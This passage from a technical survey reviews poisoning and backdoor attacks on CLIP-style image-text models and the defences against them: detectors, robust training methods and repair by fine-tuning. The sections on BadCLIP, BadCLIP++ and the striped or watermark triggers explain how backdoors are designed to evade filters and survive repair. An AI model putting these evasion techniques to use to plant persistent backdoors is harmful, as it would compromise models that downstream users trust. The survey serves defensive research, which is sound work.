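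Huang and colleagues checked whether the search works equally well for any caption by repeating it twice on their own model with "a photo of great white shark" as the target. The resulting patterns worked on only 45.37% and 13.09% of images, compared with 92.38% for the cake pattern. The researchers take this gap as strong evidence that the cakes are a real backdoor.

The comparison isn't quite fair because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches started from random values. A picture of a cake already resembles a caption about a cake, so the cake search began closer to its target. Starting from a cake picture also makes the finished pattern's resemblance to the cakes weaker evidence. A stronger test would run the same search, from the same picture, on a model trained without the 798 pairs, but Huang and colleagues report no such test. They also counted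 the cakes only in CC3M, whereas the OpenCLIP model was trained on Conceptual 12M. The repeated pictures are certainly in CC3M, and models have plausibly learned them as a trigger, but the evidence doesn't prove it.

### The need for a model that has learned the trigger

The detector works only if the first model learns the backdoor, because training on the poison moves triggered images away from the rest. A small first model would take less compute to train, but Carlini and Terzis found that their smallest models never learned the patch. With such a model, the detector might miss the poison, which would then remain in the data for the larger model that the developer trains next.

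The *TraceGuard* experiments may show how Huang and colleagues' detector performs when the model hasn't learned the trigger. On a patch backdoor in 100,000 CC3M pairs, the detector caught 4.80% of the poisoned pairs and discarded 4.95% of the clean ones. This is no better than chance, whereas the original study reported an AUC of 99.86%. The preprint doesn't state which model supplied the embeddings, but it assumes a defender who filters the data before training and relies on public pretrained encoders. If the embeddings came from an encoder that had never trained on the patch, it would represent a patched dog as a dog with a small square in the corner. Alternatively, the embeddings may have come from a first model that learned too little from the 100,000 pairs. The detector also caught no poisoned pairs in the targeted attack, but it flagged no clean pairs there either, so this result probably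 reflects the set-up more than the method.

*TraceGuard*'s own method avoids the first training run by using a public CLIP model to compute six features of each pair. Some features compare the image's nearest neighbours with the caption's. For example, a pair looks suspicious if the images nearest its photograph are all of dogs but the captions nearest its caption are all about basketball. Others are based on phrases that recur in the captions. Across 19 attacks on several kinds of model, *TraceGuard* reports that it caught 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average and discarded 5.4% of the clean ones.

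The method did less well in further tests. It removed 5% to 10% of the examples from data with no poison, and 20% when the data came from several sources. With a different public encoder, the share of BadCLIP++ examples it caught fell from 100% to 1%. It also missed every BadCLIP++ example at all four poison rates tested between zero and 5%, although in the main experiment it had caught all of them at a rate that works out at about 0.3%. A method this sensitive to the make-up of the data would be hard to rely on for a new scrape.

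### Attackers who know about the detector

Huang and colleagues tested one attack designed to evade detection. The attacker adds the SLOF outlier score of the poisoned images to the training loss, so that the model learns the backdoor and is penalized when those images stand out. The detection AUC rose from 99.86% to 100% instead of falling. The researchers argue that an attacker would have to make the images look ordinary in every possible random batch, which they consider computationally infeasible.

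Someone who only publishes pictures can't control the training process, as this attacker does. The failure of one added loss term also doesn't show that every evasion would fail. The results above suggest easier options for an attacker who can only change the data. Truthful captions lowered the detector's accuracy on every dataset, and an attack spread over several triggers and target labels still succeeded 15% of the time after filtering. A text trigger might escape detection altogether, because the detector scores only the image, and the images in the attack by Yao and colleagues are ordinary pictures of boats.

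*TraceGuard* tested its own filter against attackers who controlled only the training data. When the attacker altered BadCLIP++'s poisoned images to hide them from the filter, the attack's success rate fell from 87.4% to 8.8% even before filtering. Hiding weakened an attack on image search that uses a trigger word much less. The attacker only alternated between two wordings of the target text, and the share of poisoned examples caught fell from 100% to 12.7%. The attack's average success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

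## Training methods that resist poisoned pairs

Developers who can't find the poisoned pairs beforehand can try to weaken the association the model learns between an image and its false caption. A photograph of a dog and a caption about a basketball are harmless on their own, so the model can learn from each as long as training doesn't match them with each other. But training must still match the images and captions of true pairs, or the model won't learn how images and text relate.

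RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP are designed to resist poisoned pairs during training from scratch. A simpler method, which leaves the pairs unchanged and adds a second loss, mostly fails.

### Adding a within-modality loss

Bansal and colleagues tested a loss that compares images only with images and texts only with texts. For every image in the batch, the software makes an altered copy, and the model has to pick out each image's own copy from all the others. If $r_{ik}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and the altered copy of image $k$, the image half of the loss is

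$$
-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(r_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(r_{ik}/\tau)}
$$

The text half has the same form, with reworded captions as the copies. Learning about images from images alone was meant to make the model rely less on a link between a trigger and a caption.

Bansal and colleagues added this loss to the usual one and trained on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs. The attack success rate fell only from 99.94% to 90.72% for the patch, from 99.45% to 99.16% for the blended trigger and from 99.17% to 88.42% for the warped one. The usual loss still trains the model to match every patched image with its false caption. The added loss does little to prevent this because an altered copy of a patched image often still has the patch, which the model can use to recognise the copy.

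In 2024, Yang and colleagues argued that the added loss may help the attacker, because it gathers the patched images into a cluster that the usual loss can move towards the target label. They cite their own 2023 experiment as evidence of higher attack success, but its results don't show that. On 100,000 pairs, the backdoor worked 49% of the time with or without the added loss, and the success rate of targeted poisoning fell from 75% to 25% with it.

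The attack with truthful captions was the exception in Bansal and colleagues' tests: the added loss cut its success rate from 83.58% to 0.01%. They don't explain this, but the banana in the image predicts the caption too, and the added loss may have made the model rely more on the banana than on the patch.

Bansal and colleagues also tried the full Anti-Backdoor Learning method, which flags suspicious pairs during training and then makes the model unlearn them. It flagged 64.66% of the patched pairs but missed about 530, and the patch still worked 99.89% of the time.

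### RoCLIP: borrowing a caption from a pool

In RoCLIP, which Yang and colleagues presented in 2023, images regularly train with captions other than their own. The software keeps a pool of recent captions, equal in size to 2% of the dataset, and replaces the oldest ones after each batch. For image $x_i$ it looks up the caption in the pool with the nearest embedding:

$$
n(i) = \arg\min_{p\,\in\,\text{pool}} \lVert f(x_i) - g(p)\rVert
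$$

Here $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ the text encoder. The loss is the ordinary contrastive loss with caption $n(i)$ in place of the image's own caption:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{i,n(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{i,n(k)}/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(s_{i,n(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{k,n(i)}/\tau)}\right]
$$

Borrowed captions are less accurate than true ones, especially early in training. RoCLIP therefore uses this loss only every third epoch and the ordinary loss in the others. Throughout training, it also randomly alters images and captions as described earlier.

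A poisoned pair might combine a photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball. In RoCLIP's matching epochs, the nearest of 20,000 pooled captions is probably about a dog or some other animal, so training moves the photograph's embedding towards that caption's. The basketball caption enters the pool, where it may be matched with a picture of a real basketball. But only one epoch in three is a matching epoch, and in the others the model trains on the photograph with its false caption. Over 24 epochs, the attack is corrected in eight and continues in 16, so RoCLIP only interrupts it.

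Much of the protection comes from the alterations to images and captions. Yang and colleagues tested the alterations and the pool separately on 100,000 pairs, where the backdoor worked 42.3% of the time without a defense. Alterations alone reduced this to 0.33%, and the pool alone to 0.67%. The pool worked better against targeted poisoning, reducing the success rate to zero, while alterations left it at 12.5%. The patch was always in the top left corner, where random cropping often removes it, so a patch in the middle would have been a harder test.

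Yao and colleagues found that usable captions are scarce for many classes, which also limits the pool. If a class has 30 usable captions per million, a pool of 20,000 would contain 0.6 of them on average, so training often has to pair a clean photograph of an unusual object with a caption about something else.

### SafeCLIP: matching only the safe pairs

SafeCLIP, which Yang and colleagues published in 2024, delays the matching until it has separated pairs that look safe from pairs that look risky. It begins with five epochs in which images train only with images and captions only with captions. The loss resembles the one that failed in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, except that it replaces each embedding $z_i$ with its nearest neighbour in a pool, $\text{NN}(z_i)$:

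$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\langle \text{NN}(z_i), z_i^{+}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\langle \text{NN}(z_i), z_k^{+}\rangle/\tau)}
$$

where $z_i^{+}$ is the embedding of the altered copy. The substitution is there to keep images with the same patch from forming a tight cluster of their own.

At this stage, the two encoders have not yet been trained to match images with captions. SafeCLIP therefore trains on all pairs for one epoch with the ordinary contrastive loss, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This is enough to link large groups, such as dog pictures with dog captions, but ideally not enough for the model to learn individual poisoned pairs. When Yang and colleagues left this epoch out, 12.28% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set. One epoch reduced that to 0.09%, but a second raised it to 6.8%.

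SafeCLIP then measures the similarity between image and caption in every pair and fits two bell curves to the results, one for low similarities and one for high. A pair counts as safe if it belongs to the higher curve with a probability above 0.9. From then on, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeCLIP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}(\text{risky}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}(\text{safe, altered})
$$

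After each epoch, SafeCLIP scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

In the first five epochs, the dog photograph moves towards other dog pictures, and its basketball caption moves towards other basketball captions. The gentle epoch then links dog pictures with dog captions, which leaves the photograph far from its own caption. The method therefore classes the pair as risky and continues to train on the photograph and caption separately. If the pair later enters the safe set by mistake, the next scoring may remove it.

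On one million pairs, 11.4% of the data passed the first split. The poison rate fell from 0.05% in the full dataset to 0.000375% in this subset, which therefore held less than one poisoned pair on average. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 would have admitted 45.2% of the data, with a poison rate about 17 times as high. Training on only 11.4% of the pairs could harm accuracy, but the subset grows during training. After 64 epochs it held 80% of the data, and neither targeted poisoning nor the patch backdoor succeeded.

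### OTCCLIP: comparing parts of the image with words

*Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* presents OTCCLIP, which, like RoCLIP, matches images with captions from a pool. RoCLIP chooses captions by comparing one embedding for the whole image with one for the whole caption, which can miss details. OTCCLIP compares regions of the image with individual words or pieces of words.

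Let $S_{uv}$ be the similarity between region $u$ and word $v$, so that matching them costs $1 - S_{uv}$. Each region has a certain weight to distribute among the words, and each word has to receive a certain weight. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way of doing this:

$$
M = \min_{T \ge 0}\sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\,(1 - S_{uv}), \qquad \sum_v T_{uv} = k_u, \quad \sum_u T_{uv} = q_v
$$

$T_{uv}$ is the weight that goes from region $u$ to word $v$, and $k_u$ and $q_v$ are the fixed totals. The full method adds an entropy term that makes the minimum faster to compute. Each image gets the pooled caption with the highest score $1 - M$.

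Suppose the dog photograph has two regions of equal weight, a dog and some grass. With the caption "dog, lawn", the dog region has a similarity of 0.8 with "dog", the grass has 0.7 with "lawn", and the other combinations have 0.1. If distance is one minus similarity, the transport plan with the smallest total distance has 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, for a score of 0.75. With the caption "basketball, court", suppose the grass has a similarity of 0.3 with "court" and the other combinations have 0.1. The smallest total distance is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8, for a score of 0.2. OTCCLIP therefore pairs the photograph with "dog, lawn".

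All of each region's weight must be assigned, so a small trigger should have little influence on the choice. A ResNet-50 divides the image into 49 regions, so a patch that fills one of them would account for about 2% of the weight.

The model then trains on the reassigned pairs with

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{c} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}}
$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{c}$ is the contrastive loss with the new captions, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}}$ is the total transport cost between images and their new captions, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}}$ applies the same idea within each image and each caption. The last term is active only in every second epoch. The published pseudocode also limits the reassignment of captions to every second epoch. If the experiments followed it, the dog photograph still spent half its training with the basketball caption.

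The OTCCLIP paper also tested a version that replaced optimal transport with RoCLIP-style matching and kept the other losses. Targeted poisoning succeeded 12.5% of the time against this version and never succeeded against the version with optimal transport. If the test used 16 photographs, as the earlier ones did, the difference is two photographs.

### Reported results and later tests

The table shows what each method's own developers reported. Accuracy is zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

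| Method | Training data | Poisoned pairs | Targeted success | Patch backdoor success | Clean accuracy | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-modality loss | CC3M, 3 million | 1,500 | not tested | 99.94% → 90.72% | 19.1% → 16.6% | not reported |
| RoCLIP | CC3M sample, 1 million | 50 per target image; 150 for the patch | 93.75% → 12.5% | 78% → 0% | 9.6% → 6.6% | about 6% |
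| SafeCLIP | CC3M, 3 million | about 1,500 | 93.75% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 19.4% → 18.2% | about 30% |
| OTCCLIP | CC3M sample, 1 million | 500 or 5,000 | 93.75% → 0% | 93.25% → 0% | 9.6% → 10.5% | about 60% (estimate) |

The poison count for OTCCLIP is uncertain because the paper gives the poisoning rate as 0.05% in one sentence and 0.5% in another. Its accuracy figures for ordinary CLIP are identical to those in the RoCLIP paper, which used different training settings, so OTCCLIP's gain of 0.9 percentage points over ordinary CLIP may not come from the defence.

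Later tests of RoCLIP were much less favourable. In 2024, Yang and colleagues themselves found that it lowered zero-shot accuracy on CC3M from 19.4% to 5.8%, and by an average of 9.7 percentage points over ten test sets. Shorter training may explain part of the loss, because they trained RoCLIP for 24 epochs and the other models for 48. They also used the borrowed captions every second epoch instead of every third, to withstand a higher poison rate. With that setting, RoCLIP stopped every targeted attack when trained on one million or three million pairs, but 37.5% of attacks still succeeded on Visual Genome.

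The OTCCLIP paper reports that when RoCLIP was trained on one million CC3M pairs, 56.25% of targeted attacks succeeded, as did 23.71% of blended triggers and 26.27% of warped ones. SafeCLIP's rates on the same data were lower, at 6.25%, 5.47% and 3.43% respectively. SafeCLIP did worse on the much smaller COCO dataset, where 25% of targeted attacks and 36.67% of blended triggers succeeded.

Researchers who weren't proposing a rival training method found larger failures. Huang and colleagues report that targeted poisoning succeeded 100% of the time against both RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, and the blended trigger about half the time. They targeted only one photograph, so each 100% reflects a single failure. Yao and colleagues attacked 24 photographs and found that, with better-chosen false captions, about 71% of the attacks succeeded against RoCLIP and 64% against SafeCLIP. They trained for only ten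 epochs, which gave SafeCLIP little time after its warm-up, but their attack needed no knowledge of either defence.

The near-zero results in the table therefore depend on the attack and the training recipe. SafeCLIP has the better record of the two older methods. OTCCLIP has the best reported results, but they all come from its developers.

The papers also disagree about how much training time SafeCLIP adds. Yang and colleagues found that a SafeCLIP epoch took about as long as an ordinary one, and that most of the 30% overhead came from the warm-up. In the OTCCLIP paper's measurements, a SafeCLIP epoch took 4 hours 11 minutes, compared with 2 hours 7 minutes for OTCCLIP and 1 hour 23 minutes for RoCLIP. The paper attributes SafeCLIP's time to training on both the original and the altered version of each risky pair. The table's estimate for OTCCLIP combines these times with RoCLIP's 6% overhead.

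### How rare and how wrong the poison must be

All three methods assume that poisoned pairs are rare. Yang and colleagues tested poison rates up to 1%, at which RoCLIP held the success rate of targeted attacks to 12.5%, but the setting that achieved this lowered zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 21.3%. At a poison rate of 0.5%, SafeCLIP could no longer separate most of the poisoned pairs from the clean ones. An attacker would have to poison two million pairs to reach that rate in a scrape of 400 million, so rarity is a safe assumption for web data.

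The assumption that false captions look wrong early in training is less safe. Ordinary training can erase the difference between poisoned and clean pairs within one epoch, as noted earlier, and RoCLIP's pseudocode doesn't borrow captions until the third epoch. SafeCLIP avoids this problem by scoring pairs before normal matching begins, but it scores them by the similarity between image and caption. The similarity filter in the *TraceGuard* experiments missed most of BadCLIP++'s poisoned pairs, so SafeCLIP may miss them too.

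Poisoned pairs with truthful captions don't look wrong. If RoCLIP matches a patched image of a banana with another caption from its pool, the new caption is probably also about bananas, so the link between patch and label survives. Even so, in a test with 512 such pairs among 100,000, RoCLIP cut the attack success rate from 97.3% to zero. The caption pool can hardly explain that drop, so it probably came from RoCLIP's changes to the images.

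### Attackers who know the method

Researchers have tested each method against at least one attack designed to defeat it, but the tests were mild. For RoCLIP, Yang and colleagues chose labels for things that look alike, such as cat and dog or football and basketball, so that the method might mistakenly pair a poisoned photograph with a caption about the target label. They report that the defence still worked with 15 poisoned pairs among 100,000.

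The SafeCLIP paper tested an attack that put a trigger on pictures of the target class and kept their truthful captions, to exploit the training on images alone. SafeCLIP's first split of the data put 94.5% of these pictures in the risky set, and the trigger never caused a linear probe on the finished model to predict the target label. The paper also argued that the chain of blended images from Carlini's attack on semi-supervised learning would fail, but did not test it.

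The test of OTCCLIP used a stronger attacker, who knew the architecture and adjusted the trigger's pixels over 100 steps to reduce the transport cost between the patched image and its false caption. The attack success rate was zero on COCO and Visual Genome. However, without any defence, an ordinary patch had worked on only 31% and 6.9% of images in these datasets, respectively, and the paper doesn't report whether the adjusted trigger works on an undefended model. A test on CC3M, where the ordinary patch almost always works, would have been more informative.

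None of these attackers tried to write captions that would survive the matching. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that doing so would work better, since their captions did well against RoCLIP and SafeCLIP without being tailored to either.

### From three million pairs to a web scrape

In the papers that introduced them, the three methods were tested on no more than the roughly three million pairs in CC3M. Yang and colleagues infer from smaller samples that SafeCLIP can protect training on large datasets. With 0.05% of the training pairs poisoned, the poison rate in the safe set fell from 0.00176% with 100,000 pairs to 0.000375% with one million, then rose to 0.000606% with three million. The safe set also grew, so the number of poisoned pairs in it rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 to 3.2. Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack sometimes succeeded with three poisoned pairs, though the attacks on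 SafeCLIP with three million training pairs still failed.

SafeCLIP's schedule may not carry over to larger datasets either. It depends on a single epoch of image-caption matching at a low learning rate, and a second epoch let far more poisoned pairs into the safe set. At the same batch size, an epoch over 400 million pairs has more than 130 times as many updates as one over CC3M. If the number of updates matters more than how often the model sees each pair, even one epoch would be too much. The safe set also grows by only one percentage point per epoch. In a run of 32 epochs, the length of the LAION-400M experiment, it would grow by about 26 points after the warm-up. If it started at 18% of the pairs, as on CC3M, it would reach only about 44%, and the remaining pairs would never train with their own captions.

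The main question for RoCLIP and OTCCLIP is how large to make the caption pool. A pool of 2% of LAION-400M would hold eight million captions, and comparing every image with all of them would take 160,000 times as many comparisons as the same 2% share requires on one million pairs. Keeping the pool at 20,000 captions avoids this but leaves rare subjects without a suitable caption. OTCCLIP's comparisons also take more computation because each one requires solving a transport problem, and its developers name large datasets as a limitation for this reason.

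## Repairing or inspecting a trained model

Most people who use a CLIP-style model download the finished weights, usually without the training data. They can't filter that data or use methods such as RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, which work during training. Even users who have the data may not have the thousands of GPU-hours needed to retrain the model. Both groups can still fine-tune the model on clean image-text pairs, examine its weights for a backdoor, or screen the images they give it.

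A downloaded model may have learned a backdoor from a poisoned scrape, or its publisher may have planted one on purpose. The user can't tell which, but a publisher who controls training can plant a backdoor that is much harder to remove. The studies below all deal with backdoors and don't test whether fine-tuning corrects targeted poisoning. A search for triggers can't reveal targeted poisoning because it doesn't use a trigger.

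### CleanCLIP

Bansal and colleagues designed CleanCLIP for users who have a suspect model and some clean pairs. It fine-tunes both encoders with a combined loss:

$$
\mathcal{L} = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{within}}
$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the ordinary contrastive loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{within}}$ is the within-modality loss from the previous section, which uses altered copies of each image and caption. The weights $a$ and $b$ both default to 1.

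The repaired models were the four CC3M models from the backdoor experiments, each trained with 1,500 poisoned pairs. The fine-tuning used 100,000 clean pairs, 3.3% of the dataset, for 10 epochs in batches of 64, or about 15,600 steps compared with 1.5 million in the original training. The table shows attack success rates, including those for each loss on its own.

| Trigger | No repair | Ordinary loss only | Within-modality loss only | CleanCLIP (both) | Clean accuracy before and after CleanCLIP |
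|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.94% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 10.46% | 19.06% → 18.10% |
| Blended noise | 99.45% | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 18.33% → 18.14% |
| Warping | 99.17% | 98.0% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 18.83% → 18.69% |
| Patch with truthful captions | 83.58% | 70.12% | 0.9% | 11.08% | 19.33% → 18.99% |

The ordinary loss alone did little to remove the backdoor, probably because no clean picture contains the trigger, so nothing contradicted what the model had learned about it. The within-modality loss alone removed almost all of the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell to between 11% and 13% because the two encoders became misaligned. In the combined loss, the ordinary term keeps images and captions aligned while the within-modality term weakens the backdoor.

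The same two losses did not prevent most of these backdoors during training from scratch, because the poisoned pairs kept reinforcing the link between trigger and caption. The repair data contains no such pairs, and the within-modality term trains the image encoder without captions. The encoder must learn to distinguish images by their content, which weakens the backdoor's tendency to map every image containing the trigger to the same part of the embedding space.

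Their distance measurements support this account. In the model with the blended trigger, the average distance between a clean image and its triggered copy fell from 1.62 to 0.57, so the cosine similarity rose from 0.19 to about 0.72. In a model trained without poisoned data, it was 0.80. The triggered images also stopped forming a separate cluster.

Users with labelled images can also fine-tune the image encoder alone, as an ordinary classifier. Bansal and colleagues did this with 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs. The attack success rate dropped to zero for three of the triggers and to 0.17% for the patch with truthful captions, while the distance fell to 0.71, a similarity of about 0.65. Accuracy rose to about 41%, since the model had trained on the classes in the test. The patch had fooled their linear probe, which leaves the encoder frozen, so the repair depends on changing the encoder.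 However, supervised fine-tuning produces a classifier for one set of labels, which is of little use to someone who wants to search pictures by text.

### How much clean data the repair needs

Patch backdoors were the hardest to remove with little data. The patch still worked on 53.00% of images after CleanCLIP with 10,000 clean pairs, and on 50.32% with 50,000. Its success rate fell to 10.46% only with 100,000 pairs. Warping backdoors had almost stopped working with 10,000 pairs.

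The source of the clean pairs also mattered, and which source worked better depended on the trigger. When Bansal and colleagues used 100,000 pairs from COCO, the patch still worked on 29.31% of images and the blended trigger on none. With SBU Captions, the patch worked on 2.5% and the blended trigger on 19.74%. Clean accuracy fell from about 19% to 15% in both cases. A user who doesn't know the trigger therefore can't tell in advance which collection would work better.

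They also fine-tuned a patch backdoor into OpenAI's CLIP and then repaired the model. With 250,000 clean pairs, the attack success rate fell from 94.6% to 17% and clean accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. The trigger still works on about one picture in six, which may be enough for an attacker who can submit several.

The repair relies on the fine-tuning pairs being clean. Bansal and colleagues took theirs from a copy of CC3M that they downloaded in January 2022 and assumed was clean. But CC3M contains the repeated birthday cake images that Huang and colleagues found, and a random sample of 100,000 pairs would include about 35 of them. If these images do act as an accidental backdoor, fine-tuning on such a sample could preserve it.

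### BadCLIP: a trigger that clean data reinforces

In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) designed a patch to survive this kind of repair. Their attacker controls the training, starting from OpenAI's CLIP, fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and publishing the resulting model. (An unrelated attack with the same name, mentioned earlier, needs a specially trained text prompt.)

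In an ordinary patch attack, the pattern is arbitrary and training has to create its link to the target label. The BadCLIP attacker first adjusts the pixels of a 16 × 16 patch while leaving the clean model unchanged, until patched images already resemble the target to that model. In simplified notation, the patch minimises

$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_t + 500\,\max\big(0,\; d(\hat{x}, x_{\text{banana}}) - d(\hat{x}, x_{\text{other}}) + 1\big)
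$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is a patched image and $d$ is the distance between two image embeddings. $\mathcal{L}_t$ is low when patched images match captions about bananas. The second term is zero once a patched image is at least 1 closer to real banana photographs than to clean photographs of other things. If the distances to the banana photographs and the other photographs are 0.4 and 1.6, the expression in brackets is −0.2 and there is no penalty. If they are 1.2 and 0.8, the expression is 1.4 and the patch has to change further.

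The attacker then chooses which pictures to patch. A third are pictures the model almost classifies as bananas, a third are very unlike bananas, and a third are random. The attacker captions them all with real descriptions of bananas from the dataset.

The patch already points towards the target, so training needs to change the weights only slightly, which leaves less for fine-tuning to undo. Repair also depends on where the triggered images sit in the embedding space. In Bansal and colleagues' poisoned model, triggered images formed a cluster far from their clean versions, and CleanCLIP broke that cluster up. BadCLIP places triggered images near real bananas, so every clean banana photograph in the repair data pulls that region towards captions about bananas and helps to maintain the link that the user wants to break.

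CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs cut the attack success rate of an ordinary patch from 96.34% to 17.13%, but it cut BadCLIP's only from 98.81% to 89.60%. Patches optimised with only the text term or only the image term had lower success rates after CleanCLIP, at 74.47% and 65.24% respectively. Taking the clean pairs from SBU Captions made little difference, leaving BadCLIP's success rate at 87.21%.

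Linear probes give further evidence that the position of triggered images matters. When Liang and colleagues trained probes on these models, the ordinary patch succeeded against the probe on just 0.18% of images, compared with 96.34% against the zero-shot classifier. BadCLIP succeeded against the probe on 99.14%. A strong backdoor therefore doesn't always carry over to a probe, although comparisons in an earlier section suggested it might. A probe is most vulnerable when triggered images lie close to real photographs of the target.

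BadCLIP succeeded less often in later measurements. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) applied CleanCLIP to the poisoned model from Liang and colleagues, but with 250,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000. The attack's success rate fell to 40.1%, with almost the same clean accuracy as in the original test. The extra data may explain why the two tests differed, because the result for an ordinary patch changed sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs, but other training settings could have contributed.

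### BadCLIP++ and control of training

*BadCLIP++* (2026) extends the attack with a trigger that looks like a QR code, which would seem normal on a poster or a package. The attacker inserts a phrase about bananas at a random point in the original caption instead of replacing the caption with "a photo of a banana". The image and caption still partly match, so a similarity filter is less likely to drop the pair. The attacker also favours pictures whose embeddings are already close to the target.

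Other parts of the attack are meant to keep the model from forgetting the backdoor. One loss pulls triggered images into a tight cluster around the target. Another steers the weights into a flat region of the loss, where small weight changes, such as those from gentle fine-tuning, hardly affect the model's output. Elastic weight consolidation limits changes to the most important weights.

The paper also offers a theoretical argument. Fine-tuning moves the weights $\theta$ by a small step $\eta$ against the gradient $g_c$ of the loss on clean data. If $g_b$ is the gradient of the backdoor's own loss, the effect on that loss is approximately

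$$
\mathcal{L}_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_b, g_c\rangle
$$

When the clean fine-tuning and backdoor gradients have a positive inner product, each step of clean fine-tuning also strengthens the backdoor. *BadCLIP++* claims to prove that this holds near the poisoned weights. It describes the result as a non-increasing upper bound on attack success, which is an odd way to express persistence, since such a bound would also allow the attack to disappear. The argument also doesn't cover repairs that move the weights a long way.

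The paper reports that poisoning 0.3% of the data gave the attack a 99.99% success rate, which stayed above 99.90% under nineteen defences. Clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8%. In physical tests, the success rate was lower, at 65.03%.

The threat model includes both attackers who only add pairs to a dataset and attackers who control the training. Flattening the loss and protecting particular weights require control of the training, so someone who only publishes pictures on the web can't use these techniques. In the *TraceGuard* experiments, where the attacker controlled only the data, the attack's success rate before any filtering was 87.4%. The near-perfect survival rates are much stronger evidence of a supply-chain risk, from downloading weights published by a stranger, than of a risk from scraped data.

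The same caution applies to BadCLIP. Liang and colleagues note that an attacker could also distribute the poisoned data for others to train on, since the attack uses the standard CLIP loss. But they optimised the patch for OpenAI's weights and attacked those weights. A model trained from scratch on scraped data would develop different embeddings, and their main experiments don't show whether the patch would keep its advantage on such a model.

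### Stripes, watermarks and a stronger repair

Singh and colleagues found much simpler triggers that survive CleanCLIP and that an attacker can use without access to the model. They replaced the random noise in the usual patch with coloured stripes one pixel wide. They also blended faint stripes, faint triangles or the word "Watermarked" in red into whole images. Images with any of these triggers could end up in a scraped dataset, and many websites already watermark their photographs.

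The researchers suggest that the model learns to ignore noise-like triggers because the altered copies that CleanCLIP makes are heavily distorted and may include changes that resemble random noise. Stripes and letters don't resemble these alterations and remain visible after them. This would also explain how CleanCLIP can affect a trigger that never appears in the clean data. When the researchers added stripes to the alterations, CleanCLIP removed the backdoor triggered by blended stripes but still failed on the one triggered by the word. Increasing the weight of the within-modality loss didn't help with the striped patch, even when the weight was high enough to reduce clean accuracy.

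Their own method, Perturb and Recover (PAR), forces the model away from its poisoned state without any assumption about the trigger. Let $\phi$ and $\phi_P$ be the image encoders of the model under repair and of the original poisoned model. The average squared distance between their embeddings of the same clean images is

$$
S_\phi = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\lVert\phi(x_n)-\phi_P(x_n)\rVert^2 = 2 - \frac{2}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\cos\big(\phi(x_n),\phi_P(x_n)\big)
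$$

where $B$ is the batch size. $S_\psi$ is the same quantity for the text encoders. The training loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{1}[S_\phi \le \tau]\,S_\phi + \mathbb{1}[S_\psi \le \tau]\,S_\psi\big)
$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training therefore increases both distances until they pass the threshold $\tau$, after which only the ordinary loss matters. Singh and colleagues set $\tau$ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about −0.08, so each picture's new embedding is on average roughly at right angles to its old one. This need not ruin the model, because only the similarities between images and captions matter. The ordinary loss rebuilds those similarities from clean pairs, but it doesn't rebuild the backdoor because the clean pairs contain no examples of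 it.

The loss doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears, so the evidence that PAR works comes from experiments. If both encoders rotated all their embeddings in the same way, every distance could pass the threshold while every image kept its similarity to every caption, including false captions.

The researchers inserted backdoors into OpenAI's CLIP by fine-tuning it on 400,000 image-text pairs, 2,000 of which were poisoned. They then repaired the backdoored models using 250,000 clean pairs from CC3M. The table gives attack success rates on ImageNet.

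| Trigger | ResNet-50, no repair | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, PAR | ViT-B/32, no repair | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% | 89.9% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Blended noise | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Blended stripes | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
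| Blended triangles | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% | 99.7% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Blended text | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% | 99.8% | 62.9% | 37.3% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 40.1% | 30.4% | 95.0% | 19.6% | 18.2% |

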